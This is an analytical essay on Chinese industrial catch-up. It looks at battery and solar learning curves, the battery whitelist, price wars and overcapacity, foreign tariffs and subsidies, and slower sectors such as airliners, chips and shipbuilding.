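Barwick and colleagues estimate that in 2014 the leading Chinese suppliers' battery cells cost about $750 per kWh, compared with $650 for the Korean leaders and $550 for the Japanese. At a learning rate of 7.5%, the gap between the Chinese and the Japanese implies that the Japanese had about 16 times as much experience. On these estimates, the Chinese suppliers caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and with the Japanese by 2020. The costs are calculated from each firm's experience rather than taken from its accounts, but export prices followed a similar path. By 2020 Chinese batteries were the cheapest from any major exporting country.

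In the model, the whitelist raised Chinese suppliers' sales by 24% between 2016 and 2020 and reduced other suppliers' sales by 14%, compared with a simulation without it. Chinese battery makers gained about $3.2 billion in profit, while Chinese car buyers lost $0.8 billion through higher prices. Chinese carmakers lost money from the policy in 2016 and 2017, when some had to switch to more expensive domestic cells, but gained from 2018 as those cells became cheaper.

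Other countries lost $5.9 billion according to the January 2025 estimate, or $7.6 billion according to the revised version reported by SCCEI. Korean and Japanese battery makers lost sales and learned more slowly, which also raised costs for their European and American customers.

Subsidies and learning reinforced each other because subsidies increased sales, and the added production experience lowered costs, which increased sales further. In the revised version, subsidies alone would have raised electric-car sales in the 13 countries by 28%, learning alone by 95%, and the two together by 204%. A battery maker has only a weak incentive to start this process by itself. When CATL gains experience, it keeps about 22% of the benefit, and carmakers and their customers get most of the rest.

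The researchers also modelled the whitelist as if it had run from 2021 to 2024 instead of 2016 to 2019, and found that it would have left China as a whole worse off. One reason is that Korean and Japanese suppliers would have had five more years of sales in China, which would have put Chinese suppliers further behind. Forcing carmakers to use domestic cells would then have cost the carmakers and their customers more.

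The other reason is that batteries had already become much cheaper, so further experience would have saved less. They cost $600–800 per kWh in 2014 but less than $200 by 2021. At a learning rate of 9.2%, doubling a supplier's experience saves $64 per kWh if its batteries cost $700, but only $18 if they cost $200. The later whitelist would still have raised Chinese battery makers' profits, but only by about a tenth as much, too little to make up for the losses of car buyers and carmakers.

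The direction of this result is easier to believe than the amounts. The data end before the later whitelist, so the researchers assumed that subsidies and market structure stayed as they were in 2020. Their model also leaves out decisions to start firms or move factories, both of which protection can influence.

### What a tenfold lead is worth

Suppose an incumbent has made 100 GWh of batteries, an otherwise identical entrant has made 10 GWh, and each firm learns only from its own production. By Wright's law, the entrant's unit cost is 10^b times the incumbent's. That is about 2.1 times if the learning rate is 20%, but only 1.38 times if it is 9.2%.

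A disadvantage as large as the first figure would keep almost any newcomer out. But that figure assumes that only the company that produced the most benefits from the whole fall in an industry's costs, and the evidence from solar and batteries contradicts this. The second figure is a serious disadvantage, but a subsidy or a protected market can offset it for a few years.

The gap narrows if experience spreads between the firms. Suppose a fraction *s* of each firm's experience is useful to the other. The entrant then has the equivalent of 10 + 100*s* GWh of experience, and the incumbent has 100 + 10*s* GWh. The table gives the entrant's cost as a multiple of the incumbent's.

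| Share of experience that spreads | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate 9.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.38 |
| 4.4% | 1.87 | 1.31 |
| 25% | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A firm with little experience of its own gains a lot from a small part of another firm's, so the first quarter of that shared experience provides more than half the benefit. Chinese solar firms learned from others through shared equipment suppliers and engineers who changed jobs.

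An entrant can also save money in ways unrelated to experience. If its costs would otherwise be 1.38 times the incumbent's, it must cut them by 27% to match. Suppose newer machines save it 10%, and cheaper materials, land or wages save another 10% of what remains. If no experience spreads, its costs are still 1.12 times the incumbent's. If a quarter of the experience spreads, they fall to 0.94 times the incumbent's, even though the entrant has made only a tenth as much. With a private learning rate of 20%, the same savings and spread of experience would leave the entrant 14% more expensive.

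The incumbent can buy new machines too, but it has less reason to. It has already paid for its old line, so it gains from replacing the line only if the full cost of producing on a new one, including the investment, is lower than the running costs of the old one. The entrant has to buy a line anyway, so it will choose the latest.

Fast growth also erodes an incumbent's lead in production experience. If an industry has been growing by 50% a year, about 70% of its all-time output comes from the last three years. At 10% a year, the share is only 25%. A firm that joins a fast-growing industry and wins a large share of new sales can soon have as much experience as firms that started decades earlier, which would take far longer in a mature industry.

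A change of technology can make old experience less useful, as when solar firms moved to n-type wafers. Barwick and colleagues tried to measure how much experience carries over from one battery chemistry to another, but could not get a precise answer because more than 80% of suppliers made only one chemistry.

Experience therefore protects an incumbent best when the industry is growing slowly, the product stays the same, and most of the knowledge is in the heads of people who don't leave. Polysilicon makers had this kind of protection for a while, and module makers had much less.

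The calculation also assumes that the entrant can already run its process properly, which Northvolt never managed. Wright's law describes how costs fall once a factory works, but getting the factory to work can be harder than lowering its costs afterward.

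## How price wars removed rivals and what they cost

Most of the solar companies that failed in the early 2010s could make good panels, but panel prices fell below their costs and stayed there until they ran out of money. Northvolt, by contrast, went bankrupt because it could not make good battery cells in volume.

A price war of this kind starts when capacity exceeds demand. Each firm has idle machines and can use them only by taking customers from its rivals, so it cuts its price and the others follow. The Chinese call this involution (*neijuan*), price competition so intense that nearly all producers lose money. It can last for years because a factory may lose more money by stopping than by running at a loss.

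### Why factories keep selling at a loss

Suppose a factory makes 1 GW of panels a year and spends $90 million, or 9 cents per watt, on materials, electricity and wages. This is its cash cost, which the owner could avoid by shutting down. The building and machines cost $200 million and last ten years, so they lose $20 million of value a year. The owner also owes $10 million a year in interest. The owner bears this combined $30 million whether or not the factory runs. Adding it to the cash cost gives a full cost of 12 cents per watt.

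| Price per watt | Yearly result if the factory runs | Yearly result if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | $0 | −$30 million |
| 10 cents | −$20 million | −$30 million |
| 9 cents | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| 8 cents | −$40 million | −$30 million |

At any price between 9 and 12 cents, the owner loses money but would lose more by stopping. So when there are too many factories, the price tends to fall towards cash cost.

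Which firms then leave the market depends largely on who will lend to them. At 10 cents, the factory takes in $10 million more than its cash cost, just enough to pay the interest. At 9.5 cents, it is $5 million short of the interest. If its bank lends it the difference, it stays open, while an identical factory whose bank refuses goes bankrupt. A competitor with a cash cost of 11 cents should have closed already.

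A factory often survives its owner's bankruptcy. If a new owner buys the plant for $50 million without borrowing, yearly depreciation drops to $5 million and the full cost to 9.5 cents. The plant can then make a profit at the price that bankrupted the firm that built it, which puts more pressure on its competitors.

In China, local governments often cover the shortfall, since the city would lose jobs and tax revenue if a company closed. Martin Schachinger, a German solar wholesaler, told Grist, an American environmental news site, that he had expected the Chinese panel maker TaleSun to leave the market five years ago, but it still exists. *Beyond Overcapacity* (Gunter, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes the same problem in the car industry. Many weak carmakers left when subsidies shrank, but consolidation then slowed because local governments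 protected the rest.

### The solar failures of 2011 to 2013

By 2011 Chinese solar plants were using just under half their capacity, and European governments were cutting the subsidies that paid for most of the world's panels. Panel prices fell by more than half between early 2011 and the end of 2012.

American companies were among the first to fail. Evergreen Solar filed for bankruptcy in August 2011, and Solyndra, which had a federal guarantee for $535 million of loans, followed a few weeks later. Both had designed products that used little or no polysilicon, which was no longer much of an advantage once the polysilicon shortage ended.

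In Germany, Q-Cells, the world's largest cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012, and the Korean conglomerate Hanwha bought it later that year. The engineering group Bosch gave up on solar in 2013 after losing about €2.4 billion. Bosch could have afforded to continue, but a private company with better uses for its money has less reason to wait for prices to recover than a city whose main employer is a solar factory.

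Large Chinese firms failed too. In 2012 the city of Xinyu agreed to cover about 500 million yuan of debt owed by LDK, its local wafer maker. LDK still missed bond payments the next year, and its holding company went into provisional liquidation in 2014. Suntech had expensive silicon contracts and had also accepted as security about €560 million of German government bonds that may never have existed. It defaulted on $541 million of its own bonds in March 2013, and its main subsidiary entered bankruptcy within days. Another Chinese company, Shunfeng, bought the subsidiary for about 3 billion yuan and kept its factories running.

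The price war ruined badly financed firms in all three countries, but China kept more of its factories, helped by a home market that Beijing had begun to subsidise. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, producers based in its member states had 80% of the world market for panels in 2005 and less than 10% in 2023.

The OECD suggests that government support may have helped Chinese firms withstand low prices for longer. It is right to be cautious, because by 2011 Chinese firms also had bigger factories and lower costs. They would probably have won without subsidies, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer survivors.

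### The solar glut of 2023 to 2026

The latest solar price war has mostly been among Chinese firms. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. Polysilicon prices fell by over 70% and then by another 40%, a total drop of more than 80% in two years. Grist cites a Rhodium Group estimate that Chinese factories can make roughly twice as many solar products as the world buys.

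Much of the surplus went into warehouses. The world made about 40% more modules than it needed in 2023 and about 30% more in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026*. Stocks in Europe and North America grew to cover roughly two years of installations.

The largest listed solar companies earned an average operating margin of around 10% from 2015 to 2023. More than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers now report net losses, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). Together they lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 and almost $5.5 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese solar manufacturers announced another $1.5 billion of losses.

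These losses are large for the companies but small per watt sold. Spread over the nearly 700 GW of panels installed worldwide in 2025, $5.5 billion is about 0.8 cents per watt, or a little under a tenth of the price of a panel. Panels would therefore still have been very cheap if Chinese firms had broken even.

The six largest manufacturers lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Five of them have debts worth more than 75% of their assets. The figures for each firm in 陆's news report *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (2026) imply that the combined loss was only about 4% smaller than a year earlier. The quarterly loss fell from roughly 9 billion yuan in the second quarter to 7 billion in the third, but one of the six, TCL Zhonghuan, said that prices were still hovering around cash cost.

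Falling demand in China has made the recovery harder. The country installed 110.8 GW of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

Polysilicon has the worst surplus. Stocks reached a record 600,000 tonnes in August, enough to supply the world's wafer makers for more than six months, according to BloombergNEF figures cited in *54 Prozent weniger Zubau* (Hammer, 2026). That means wafer makers use less than 100,000 tonnes a month. Chinese polysilicon makers expected to run their plants at about 35% of capacity in October and still produce 105,000 tonnes. At full capacity they could produce about 300,000 tonnes a month, three times what the world needs.

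#### Beijing's campaign against involution

Chinese officials have tried several ways of ending the price war, and some have worked against each other. Polysilicon producers had a $7 billion plan to reduce overcapacity by having the leading firms buy weaker plants and close them. China's competition regulator halted it in early January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). An analyst quoted there thought the regulator did not want to support coordination that might look anti-competitive. Polysilicon prices then fell more than 40% by late July.

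In April the government ended a 9% tax rebate on exported panels. Foreign buyers hurried to order before the deadline, which raised prices, at least for a while. By late January, export prices for the most common type of module had risen more than 30% since the start of the year. But many buyers had only brought purchases forward, which left less demand for later in the year.

In August eight leading polysilicon producers promised not to sell below cost (Willis 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders*). Such a pledge is hard to keep, because if the others keep their prices up, any one producer can fill its idle plants by charging slightly less. An earlier attempt at self-discipline, led by the industry association, did not stop prices from falling.

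The newest rules may be stronger because they don't depend on firms' goodwill. Regulators have introduced limits on energy use and a common method of calculating costs, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (September 2026). The common method should let them prove that a firm is selling below cost, while the energy limits would force the least efficient plants to close. The ministry issued the mandatory standards in July, but they take effect only in January 2027. JA Solar expects substandard capacity to start leaving the market by the end of 2026. How much closes will depend on whether local governments enforce the rules against employers in their area.

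### Price wars in batteries and electric cars

Battery pack prices have fallen by 30% since 2023 and solar module prices by about 50%, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. Price competition explains only part of the fall in battery prices, because lithium was also about 80% cheaper at the start of 2024 than a year earlier.

Chinese factories can still make about four times as many battery cells as China needs. The main difference from solar is that one firm, CATL, is well ahead of the others. It made an operating profit of more than $8.5 billion in 2024, over ten times as much as the next three Chinese battery firms combined. CATL can match almost any smaller competitor's price and still make money, so low prices mostly hurt weaker makers and suppliers. Operating margins at the largest producers of cathode material fell from over 15% in 2017 to less than 3% in 2025.

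The car price war began around the start of 2023, when Tesla cut its prices in China and domestic firms followed. BYD made some of the largest cuts, including up to 34% in May 2025. Several electric-car makers have since failed. WM Motor filed for bankruptcy in 2023, HiPhi stopped production in 2024, Jiyue collapsed at the end of that year, and the parent company of Neta entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. No reliable count of exits exists, partly because many companies that registered during the boom sold few cars.

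Profits have fallen across the whole car industry, including petrol cars. Profit was 7.8% of sales in 2017 and 4.1% in 2025 (世界新聞網, *中國車企太捲 9月利潤率殺到1.4%*, 2026). It fell to 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026 and to 1.4% in September, the lowest ever for a single month (Yicai Global, *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars*, 2026). Total car-industry profits fell 23% over those nine months, while profits at all large Chinese industrial firms rose 15.5% (Gasgoo, *Where Did the Auto Industry's Profits Go?*, 2026).

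Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association, names the price war as the root cause. But his own figures show that revenue per vehicle rose by 5.8% in the first nine months of 2026, while costs rose by 7%, partly because metals and chips became more expensive. These figures seem to include parts makers, and they would also rise if firms shifted to more expensive cars, so they are weak evidence about the price of any one model. Competition seems to have stopped carmakers from passing on higher costs this year.

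The strongest firms have turned to exports to escape the price war at home. UA.News' *BYD’s third-quarter profit fell short of expectations* (2026) reports that BYD's profit rose 28% in the third quarter of 2026 to about 10 billion yuan, although its profit for the first nine months fell 4.2%. It adds that BYD's profits increasingly come from foreign sales, which have higher margins. Geely exported 40% of the cars it sold that quarter, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The price war therefore pushes Chinese carmakers into the incumbents' other markets. Within China, foreign companies' share of car sales nearly halved in about four years, Gunter and colleagues report.

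### What duties and subsidies achieved

Rival governments responded with import duties, minimum prices and subsidies for domestic factories. The table lists the main measures. The figures for domestic production from 2023 onwards come from the IEA.

| Measure | Domestic production | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| American solar duties, from 2012 | Several remaining makers failed by 2017 | World share kept rising |
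| European minimum price for Chinese panels, 2013–2018 | No lasting recovery | World share kept rising |
| American solar tariffs with tax credits, 2023–2025 | Rose from about 15% of demand to about half | Still about 80% of world module output |
| American battery tariffs with tax credits, 2023–2025 | Rose from about 45% of demand to 70% | Still over 80% of world cell output |
| European duties on Chinese electric cars, from October 2024 | Some Chinese firms are building plants in Europe | Exports doubled in 2025 |

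The first American duties added about 24 to 36% to the price of panels from the main Chinese suppliers. They applied to cells made in China, so Chinese firms put Taiwanese cells in their panels. When the United States closed this loophole, the firms built factories in South-East Asia. China retaliated with duties on American polysilicon, so American producers lost much of their largest market. Suniva, an American cell maker, and SolarWorld, the German firm that had asked for the duties, became insolvent in 2017.

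The United States has had better results since 2023 by paying factories directly as well as taxing imports. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a company receives a credit of 7 cents for each watt of modules it makes in the country and another 4 cents for each watt of cells. Together, these credits nearly equal the price of a Chinese panel. Other parts of the law gave solar developers a larger tax credit if they used American components, and limited the electric car credit to cars that met rules on where their batteries and minerals came from. The IEA finds that the production credits make American modules among the cheapest in the world to produce.

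But this protection was expensive. The IEA estimates that higher tariffs would have nearly tripled the average cost of modules in the United States between 2023 and 2025. New domestic production and other changes in supply offset about half of the increase, so the cost still roughly doubled. Modules make up only 10 to 15% of the price of a rooftop system in many rich countries, so the increase is easier to bear. Battery cells became almost 10% more expensive in the United States between 2024 and 2025.

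Most of the new solar production is also module assembly, the easiest stage. American module makers still rely on foreign components, and several companies cancelled polysilicon, wafer and cell projects after Congress shortened the tax credits in 2025. Much of the new battery output comes from Korean and Japanese companies. This keeps production away from Chinese firms, but it doesn't give the United States battery makers of its own.

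The European Union set milder duties of 17 to 35%, depending on the company, and applied them only to battery-electric cars. Chinese imports make up around 20% of electric-car sales there, and the IEA expects the duties to keep that share from rising much before 2035. Chinese firms can sell plug-in hybrids instead, so the EU is considering restrictions on those too. BYD also plans to start mass production in Hungary by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the share of China's electric-car exports going to emerging economies has risen from less than 5% in 2020 to nearly 40%.

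Tariffs can therefore protect one market, but other countries keep buying from China. The IEA projects that China's share of the world's module supply will fall from 80% in 2024 to only a little over 70% in 2030, with India gaining the most.

### The incumbents that survived

First Solar, an American company, is the best-known survivor of the solar price wars. It coats glass with a thin film of cadmium telluride, which needs no polysilicon or wafers. Because it developed the production process itself, Chinese newcomers couldn't buy the same factory from Centrotherm. It had little debt and sold mainly to large solar farms. Even so, it closed its German factory and cut about 2,000 jobs in 2012. American duties on silicon panels later protected it without affecting the panels it made abroad, and production tax credits have provided much of its profit since 2023.

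Other incumbents survived by finding a richer owner or different customers. Q-Cells' new owner, Hanwha, kept the company going, moved its cell production to Asia and later built factories in the US state of Georgia. Wacker, a German polysilicon maker, sells more of its output to chipmakers, who pay extra for purer silicon. The largest Japanese and Korean battery makers together earned just over $1 billion in operating profit in 2024, with help from American tax credits.

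Meyer Burger, a Swiss company that switched from making solar equipment to making panels, had none of these advantages. It shut its German factory in 2024, according to Power Peak Digest, and its American one in May 2025 because it could not get financing. The American factory closed despite tariffs and tax credits, which suggests that protection helps only if a firm can survive long enough to use it.

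### Strategy or waste?

One view is that China uses price wars to gain control of industries. Gunter and colleagues call overcapacity a feature of Xi Jinping's economic policy rather than a fault, and argue that Beijing puts self-reliance and economic security ahead of profit. Solar fits this view, since foreign producers closed and Chinese producers took their customers.

Dominance has also given Beijing power over other countries. The IEA estimates that if China stopped exporting batteries and their components, electric-car factories elsewhere would lose $17 billion of output a month. A halt to solar exports would cost foreign module plants much less, about $1 billion a month. Still, compared with the battery figure, the $5.5 billion that Chinese solar firms lost in 2025 looks like a modest price for a similar position in solar.

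The other view is that these price wars are a waste that Beijing can't stop. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that central agencies struggle to control what happens in the provinces, and that the collapse of the property market left China more dependent on manufacturing for growth. Household consumption is only about 39% of the economy, so factories make more than Chinese people can buy. Officials have spent years asking solar firms to show restraint, with little success.

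The winning solar firms mostly didn't raise their prices after most foreign competitors had disappeared, which suggests that the price wars weren't a deliberate business strategy. Their 10% margin between 2015 and 2023 was about the same as that of the world's 500 largest listed manufacturers. Chinese firms kept entering the industry and competing away any extra profit.

Both views can be true because the firms, the cities and Beijing want different things. A panel maker cuts prices to keep its lines busy, and a city lends it money to save jobs. Together they can keep prices low for longer than most foreign companies can survive, even if neither plans to defeat those companies. Beijing gets a dominant industry without organising a price war, which probably makes it less willing to take the painful steps needed to end one.

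I think the solar price war is now better described as waste than as strategy. The 2011–2013 price war removed many foreign producers while they still had a significant share of the market. By 2023, foreign firms had less than a tenth of it, so most of the later losses only determined which Chinese companies would survive, though they did some further damage abroad by discouraging new entrants. Incumbent carmakers still have much more to lose, and the price war in cars is still taking customers from them in China and elsewhere.

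Such a price war also requires spare capacity. Chinese memory-chip makers are earning high profits now because memory is scarce, so they have no reason to sell near cash cost. A late entrant in AI hardware could start driving out incumbents this way only after the industry had built more factories than its customers needed.

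## Industries where the same approach was slower

China has also spent decades supporting industries in which its firms still trail. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars are well known because China won them, so a forecast based only on those three suffers from selection bias.

Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, named ten sectors and set numerical targets for many products. Because the plan predates the results, its sectors were not chosen with hindsight. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a May 2025 review for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that Chinese firms had taken market share from foreign ones in every sector but led the world in only a few: electric vehicles, renewable power, telecoms equipment, drones and some kinds of ship. In high-end machine tools, they had about 15% of the home market, against a target of 80%. Outside electric vehicles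 and power generation, China still depended on foreign firms for the most advanced technology in nearly every sector.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that China met or exceeded many of its targets. The two reviews use partly different standards, since a firm can meet Beijing's target and still be well behind the best foreign company. The commission also reports mixed results in aviation, new materials and chips, which it links to specialised intellectual property that incumbents guard closely.

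Even this list isn't a random sample, because Beijing chose sectors it thought it could win, and Chinese firms were already strong in high-speed rail. But the list does include failures.

### Combustion-engine cars

China invited foreign carmakers into joint ventures in the 1980s, and until 2022 most of them could build cars there only with a local partner. High import duties protected the cars these ventures made. Rhodium's review lists cars, chips and software among the government's highest priorities from 1998 to 2006.

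After forty years of this approach, foreign firms still sold around 60% of the combustion-engine cars bought in China in the first eight months of 2024, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese exports of such cars grew fivefold between 2020 and 2024, partly because domestic factories had spare capacity. Their share, apparently of the market outside China, was flat at 4.7% in 2023 and 2024. Chinese electric-car makers already had 17% there.

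Engines held Chinese carmakers back because their foreign partners kept the know-how. Chinese brands could buy older engines from Mitsubishi's ventures in China, which were good enough for cheap cars. Multinationals still dominate engine control systems and anti-lock brakes.

Rhodium Group attributes part of the contrast with electric cars to unequal government support. A 2012 government plan covered fuel-efficient cars as well as electric ones, while its 2020 successor covered only electric ones. That may explain some of the recent gap, but it can't explain the first three decades, when Beijing was trying to promote combustion cars.

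### Airliners

China flew a large passenger jet, the Y-10, in 1980 and then dropped it. The current effort began in 2008, when the state founded the planemaker COMAC to build the C919, a single-aisle jet for about 160 passengers that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. The C919 first flew in 2017 and entered service in May 2023, fifteen years after its launch. Airliners are hard for incumbents too. Bombardier, an established Canadian planemaker, launched a slightly smaller jet in 2008 and had it in service by 2016, but ran so far over budget that it handed control of the programme to Airbus.

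Lack of money does not seem to have slowed the planemaker COMAC. Residual Research, an anonymous blog, puts government support for COMAC at $49–72 billion, a figure it appears to take from a 2020 CSIS report. If that is roughly right, COMAC alone received about half as much support as CSIS counted for the whole electric-car industry up to 2020.

COMAC had delivered 44 C919s by late November 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on the South China Morning Post. A source in the report expected about 15 deliveries in 2026, against a target of 28. COMAC also delivered 15 in 2025, after starting that year with a target of 75, according to ch-aviation. Airbus delivers 15 A320-family jets in about nine days.

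COMAC's C919 seems to be a usable design, but the company still can't make many of them. Each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for an A320, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of an industry report.

The C919's engines come from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. COMAC has to ask Washington to approve them one at a time, a source told the South China Morning Post, and airframes without engines are now waiting outside the Shanghai factory. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* also describes limits on other American parts. But export licences explain only part of the delay. Washington suspended engine exports for just a few weeks in 2025, and COMAC had delivered only 13 jets the year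 before, according to Gulf Times' *China’s Comac on track to miss C919 delivery target by half* (2025). COMAC has also been short of workers, and other foreign suppliers have delivered late.

A Chinese engine for COMAC's C919, the CJ-1000A, may receive its certificate in 2027 or 2028, according to HK01's *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%*. Regulators treat a new engine as a major design change, so COMAC will have far more to test than a solar panel maker that changes its glass supplier. It will have to check again how the wing performs, what loads the structure bears and whether the engine works properly with the flight controls.

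Another obstacle is that most foreign airlines want a certificate from the European or American regulator before they consider a new model. European certification of the C919 could take until 2031, according to the longest estimate reported by AviTrader (2025). European test pilots had found no major hardware risks by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*), but the approval date was still unclear. An executive at the parent company of Malaysia Airlines said that Western certification would improve the jet's chances (Chen, 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*).

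Airlines also have to believe that spare parts and repairs will be available wherever they fly. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* (2026) points out that Chinese airlines could keep COMAC's factory going without foreign customers, but their orders would do little to convince airlines elsewhere.

### Mature-node logic chips

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. "Mature" nodes are usually those of 28 nm and above. Logic chips made on mature nodes control car seats, washing machines and factory equipment.

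China began its big chip projects in the 1990s. SMIC, its largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), dates from 2000. Since 2014 a national fund has raised roughly 690 billion yuan in three rounds for chips of all kinds, and cities have added their own money. By 2024 Chinese firms had around 27% of world production at 28–65 nm and 20% at 90–180 nm, according to Paul Triolo in CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*. Those shares are substantial, but after more than twenty years they are still far smaller than the share Chinese solar firms had after ten.

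Incumbent makers of mature-node chips have mostly old plants that are already paid for, so they can make money at prices that would leave a new plant with a loss. A new 90 nm line also makes much the same chip as an old one, whereas in solar the latest line made a better panel more cheaply. Getting manufacturing equipment was a lesser obstacle, because foreign makers sold most of what a mature-node plant needs and American export controls have focused on more advanced chips.

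The incumbents also have their customers' trust. Makers of cars and medical devices test a chip at length before they use it, then keep buying it for years. A 30% discount on a 50-cent chip saves 15 cents, while a faulty chip can lead to a recall. Triolo judges Chinese mature-node chips competitive in some consumer electronics but significantly less reliable in cars.

#### Will these chips go the way of solar panels?

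Triolo argues that mature chips won't be overproduced the way solar panels were. Mature chips don't form a single market as panels do, because a plant that makes power chips can't easily switch to radio chips. Foundries build to order, often under long contracts, so they have little reason to pile up unsold stock. Chipmakers also prefer to keep some spare capacity, perhaps 15–20%, in case of fires, earthquakes and sudden demand.

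He mainly argues that Chinese chipmakers are expanding to supply China. In about five years, SMIC went from selling 60% of its output to foreign customers to selling nearly 80% at home. An unpublished industry study he saw estimates that Chinese plants could meet about 90% of Chinese demand for mature chips by 2030, up from 37% in 2020, which would still leave no surplus to export. Ebrahimi (2024), in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, agrees that a direct flood of exports is unlikely, but expects Western chipmakers to lose their Chinese customers and sell those chips elsewhere, pushing down prices in other markets.

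Others expect the flood to come. Dan Hutcheson, a chip analyst, writes in *China's IC Market Flooding* that China's capacity could cover almost all demand for such chips and that prices in China have already collapsed. Bits&Chips reports that the head of TSMC, the world's largest foundry, called the concern about overcapacity valid. The historian Chris Miller has warned that a third of the world's chip plants under construction are in China and threaten Western firms' profits. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* describes how a price war could start if foundries became desperate to fill idle plants, though it calls the data on utilisation inconclusive.

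The disagreement is partly because nobody knows how much of China's capacity works well. In CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* (November 2024), Andreas Schumacher quotes an industry executive who sorts Chinese plants into those that are idle or unproductive, those that are small and inefficient, and those that can compete with anyone. Demand is also hard to measure. One European chipmaker says that about half of what it ships to China leaves again inside finished goods, and Schumacher estimates that a full forecast would have to cover about 80 uses.

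Bernstein, a research firm, estimated in May 2024 that China would need about four more years to meet its own needs in mature logic chips if it kept spending as it had in 2023. That is only a couple of years earlier than Triolo's study suggests. The two camps disagree mainly about whether China will stop building once it can meet those needs.

Experience with solar and batteries gives some reason to doubt it. Cities kept financing solar factories when the world already had too many, and they finance chip plants too. A focus on the home market is little reassurance, because CATL built its business on Chinese customers, protected by the whitelist, before it sold widely abroad. Triolo himself raises the possibility that Chinese carmakers could export Chinese chips inside their cars.

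A price war seems likely in the more standard chips. Schumacher cites an executive's estimate that some Chinese chips already sell for up to 30% less than Western ones. A price war should take longer to reach chips for cars and medical equipment, since a low price does not shorten the testing they require.

### Ships

Shipbuilding is a useful check because China took the lead without a new technology. Beijing made the industry a priority in the early 2000s, when Korea and Japan led, and by about 2010 China was the largest producer. The economists Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur estimate that the state provided more than 500 billion yuan in support between 2006 and 2013.

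Chinese yards began mostly with bulk carriers, which are simple ships, and moved on to more complex ones. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese yards' share of liquefied natural gas carriers, a hard-to-build type that Korean yards had dominated, rose from 7% in 2017 to over 30% in 2024. China still relies on foreign technology for marine engines and high-end design software.

A ship has many parts, and no bank will finance one without a safety certificate, but shipyards could get both the engine and the certificate from outsiders. European engine designers license their designs to yards and engine builders in any country, and the independent societies that certify ships will inspect a Chinese yard as readily as a Korean one. COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, has no similarly open source of engines or certification. It needs US government permission for its engines, and European or American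 approval for most foreign sales.

High-speed trains are another complex product that China mastered quickly. From 2004 the government required Kawasaki, Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier to work with Chinese manufacturers if they wanted to bid for its orders. Chinese firms had about 85% of the home market by 2009. Much the same bargain had failed in cars, but in trains a single state buyer could play the four suppliers against each other.

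### What theories of catching up predict

The innovation economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that a late entrant has two good times to enter an industry. When a technology is mature, the machines contain much of the know-how, and anyone with enough capital can buy them. When a technology is new, the entrant needs scientific knowledge, but nobody has much experience yet and plants are still small. Incumbents' experience matters most between these two stages. Solar panels fit the first case and electric cars the second. Mature chips fit the theory poorly, because the technology is old and the machines are on sale, yet Chinese firms have advanced slowly.

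Keun Lee and Franco Malerba added in 2017 that a window can also open through a change in demand or government policy, and that the outcome partly depends on how incumbents and latecomers respond. China's battery whitelist was a policy window. Incumbents often respond badly because a new technology devalues what they already own, as many carmakers did with electric cars. However, Lee and Malerba based their account on industries where leadership changed hands, so it has the same selection problem as an account based on the Chinese successes.

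Joern Huenteler, Tobias Schmidt and colleagues traced patents in solar panels and wind turbines and found that solar innovation moved early from the product to the manufacturing process, as it usually does in mass-produced goods. Wind turbines have many interacting parts, and engineers kept redesigning one after another. A late entrant with large, busy factories should therefore learn faster in solar. But six of the ten largest turbine makers are now Chinese, so complexity does not keep out late entrants that have a large home market to learn in.

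### Which traits go with speed

The table rates seven industries on five traits. The ratings are rough judgements. The years run from the start of the Chinese push or entry to when China ranked first in world output.

| Industry | Production equipment on open sale | Few parts that must work together | Buyers accept it quickly | Standard product | New technology cancelled incumbents' experience | Years to first place |
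|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 6 |
| Batteries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 6 |
| Electric cars | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| Ships | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | About 7 |
| Combustion cars | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not after 40 |
| Airliners | Mostly | No | No | No | No | Not after 18 |
| Mature-node chips | Mostly | Yes | No, for cars | No | No | Not after 26 |

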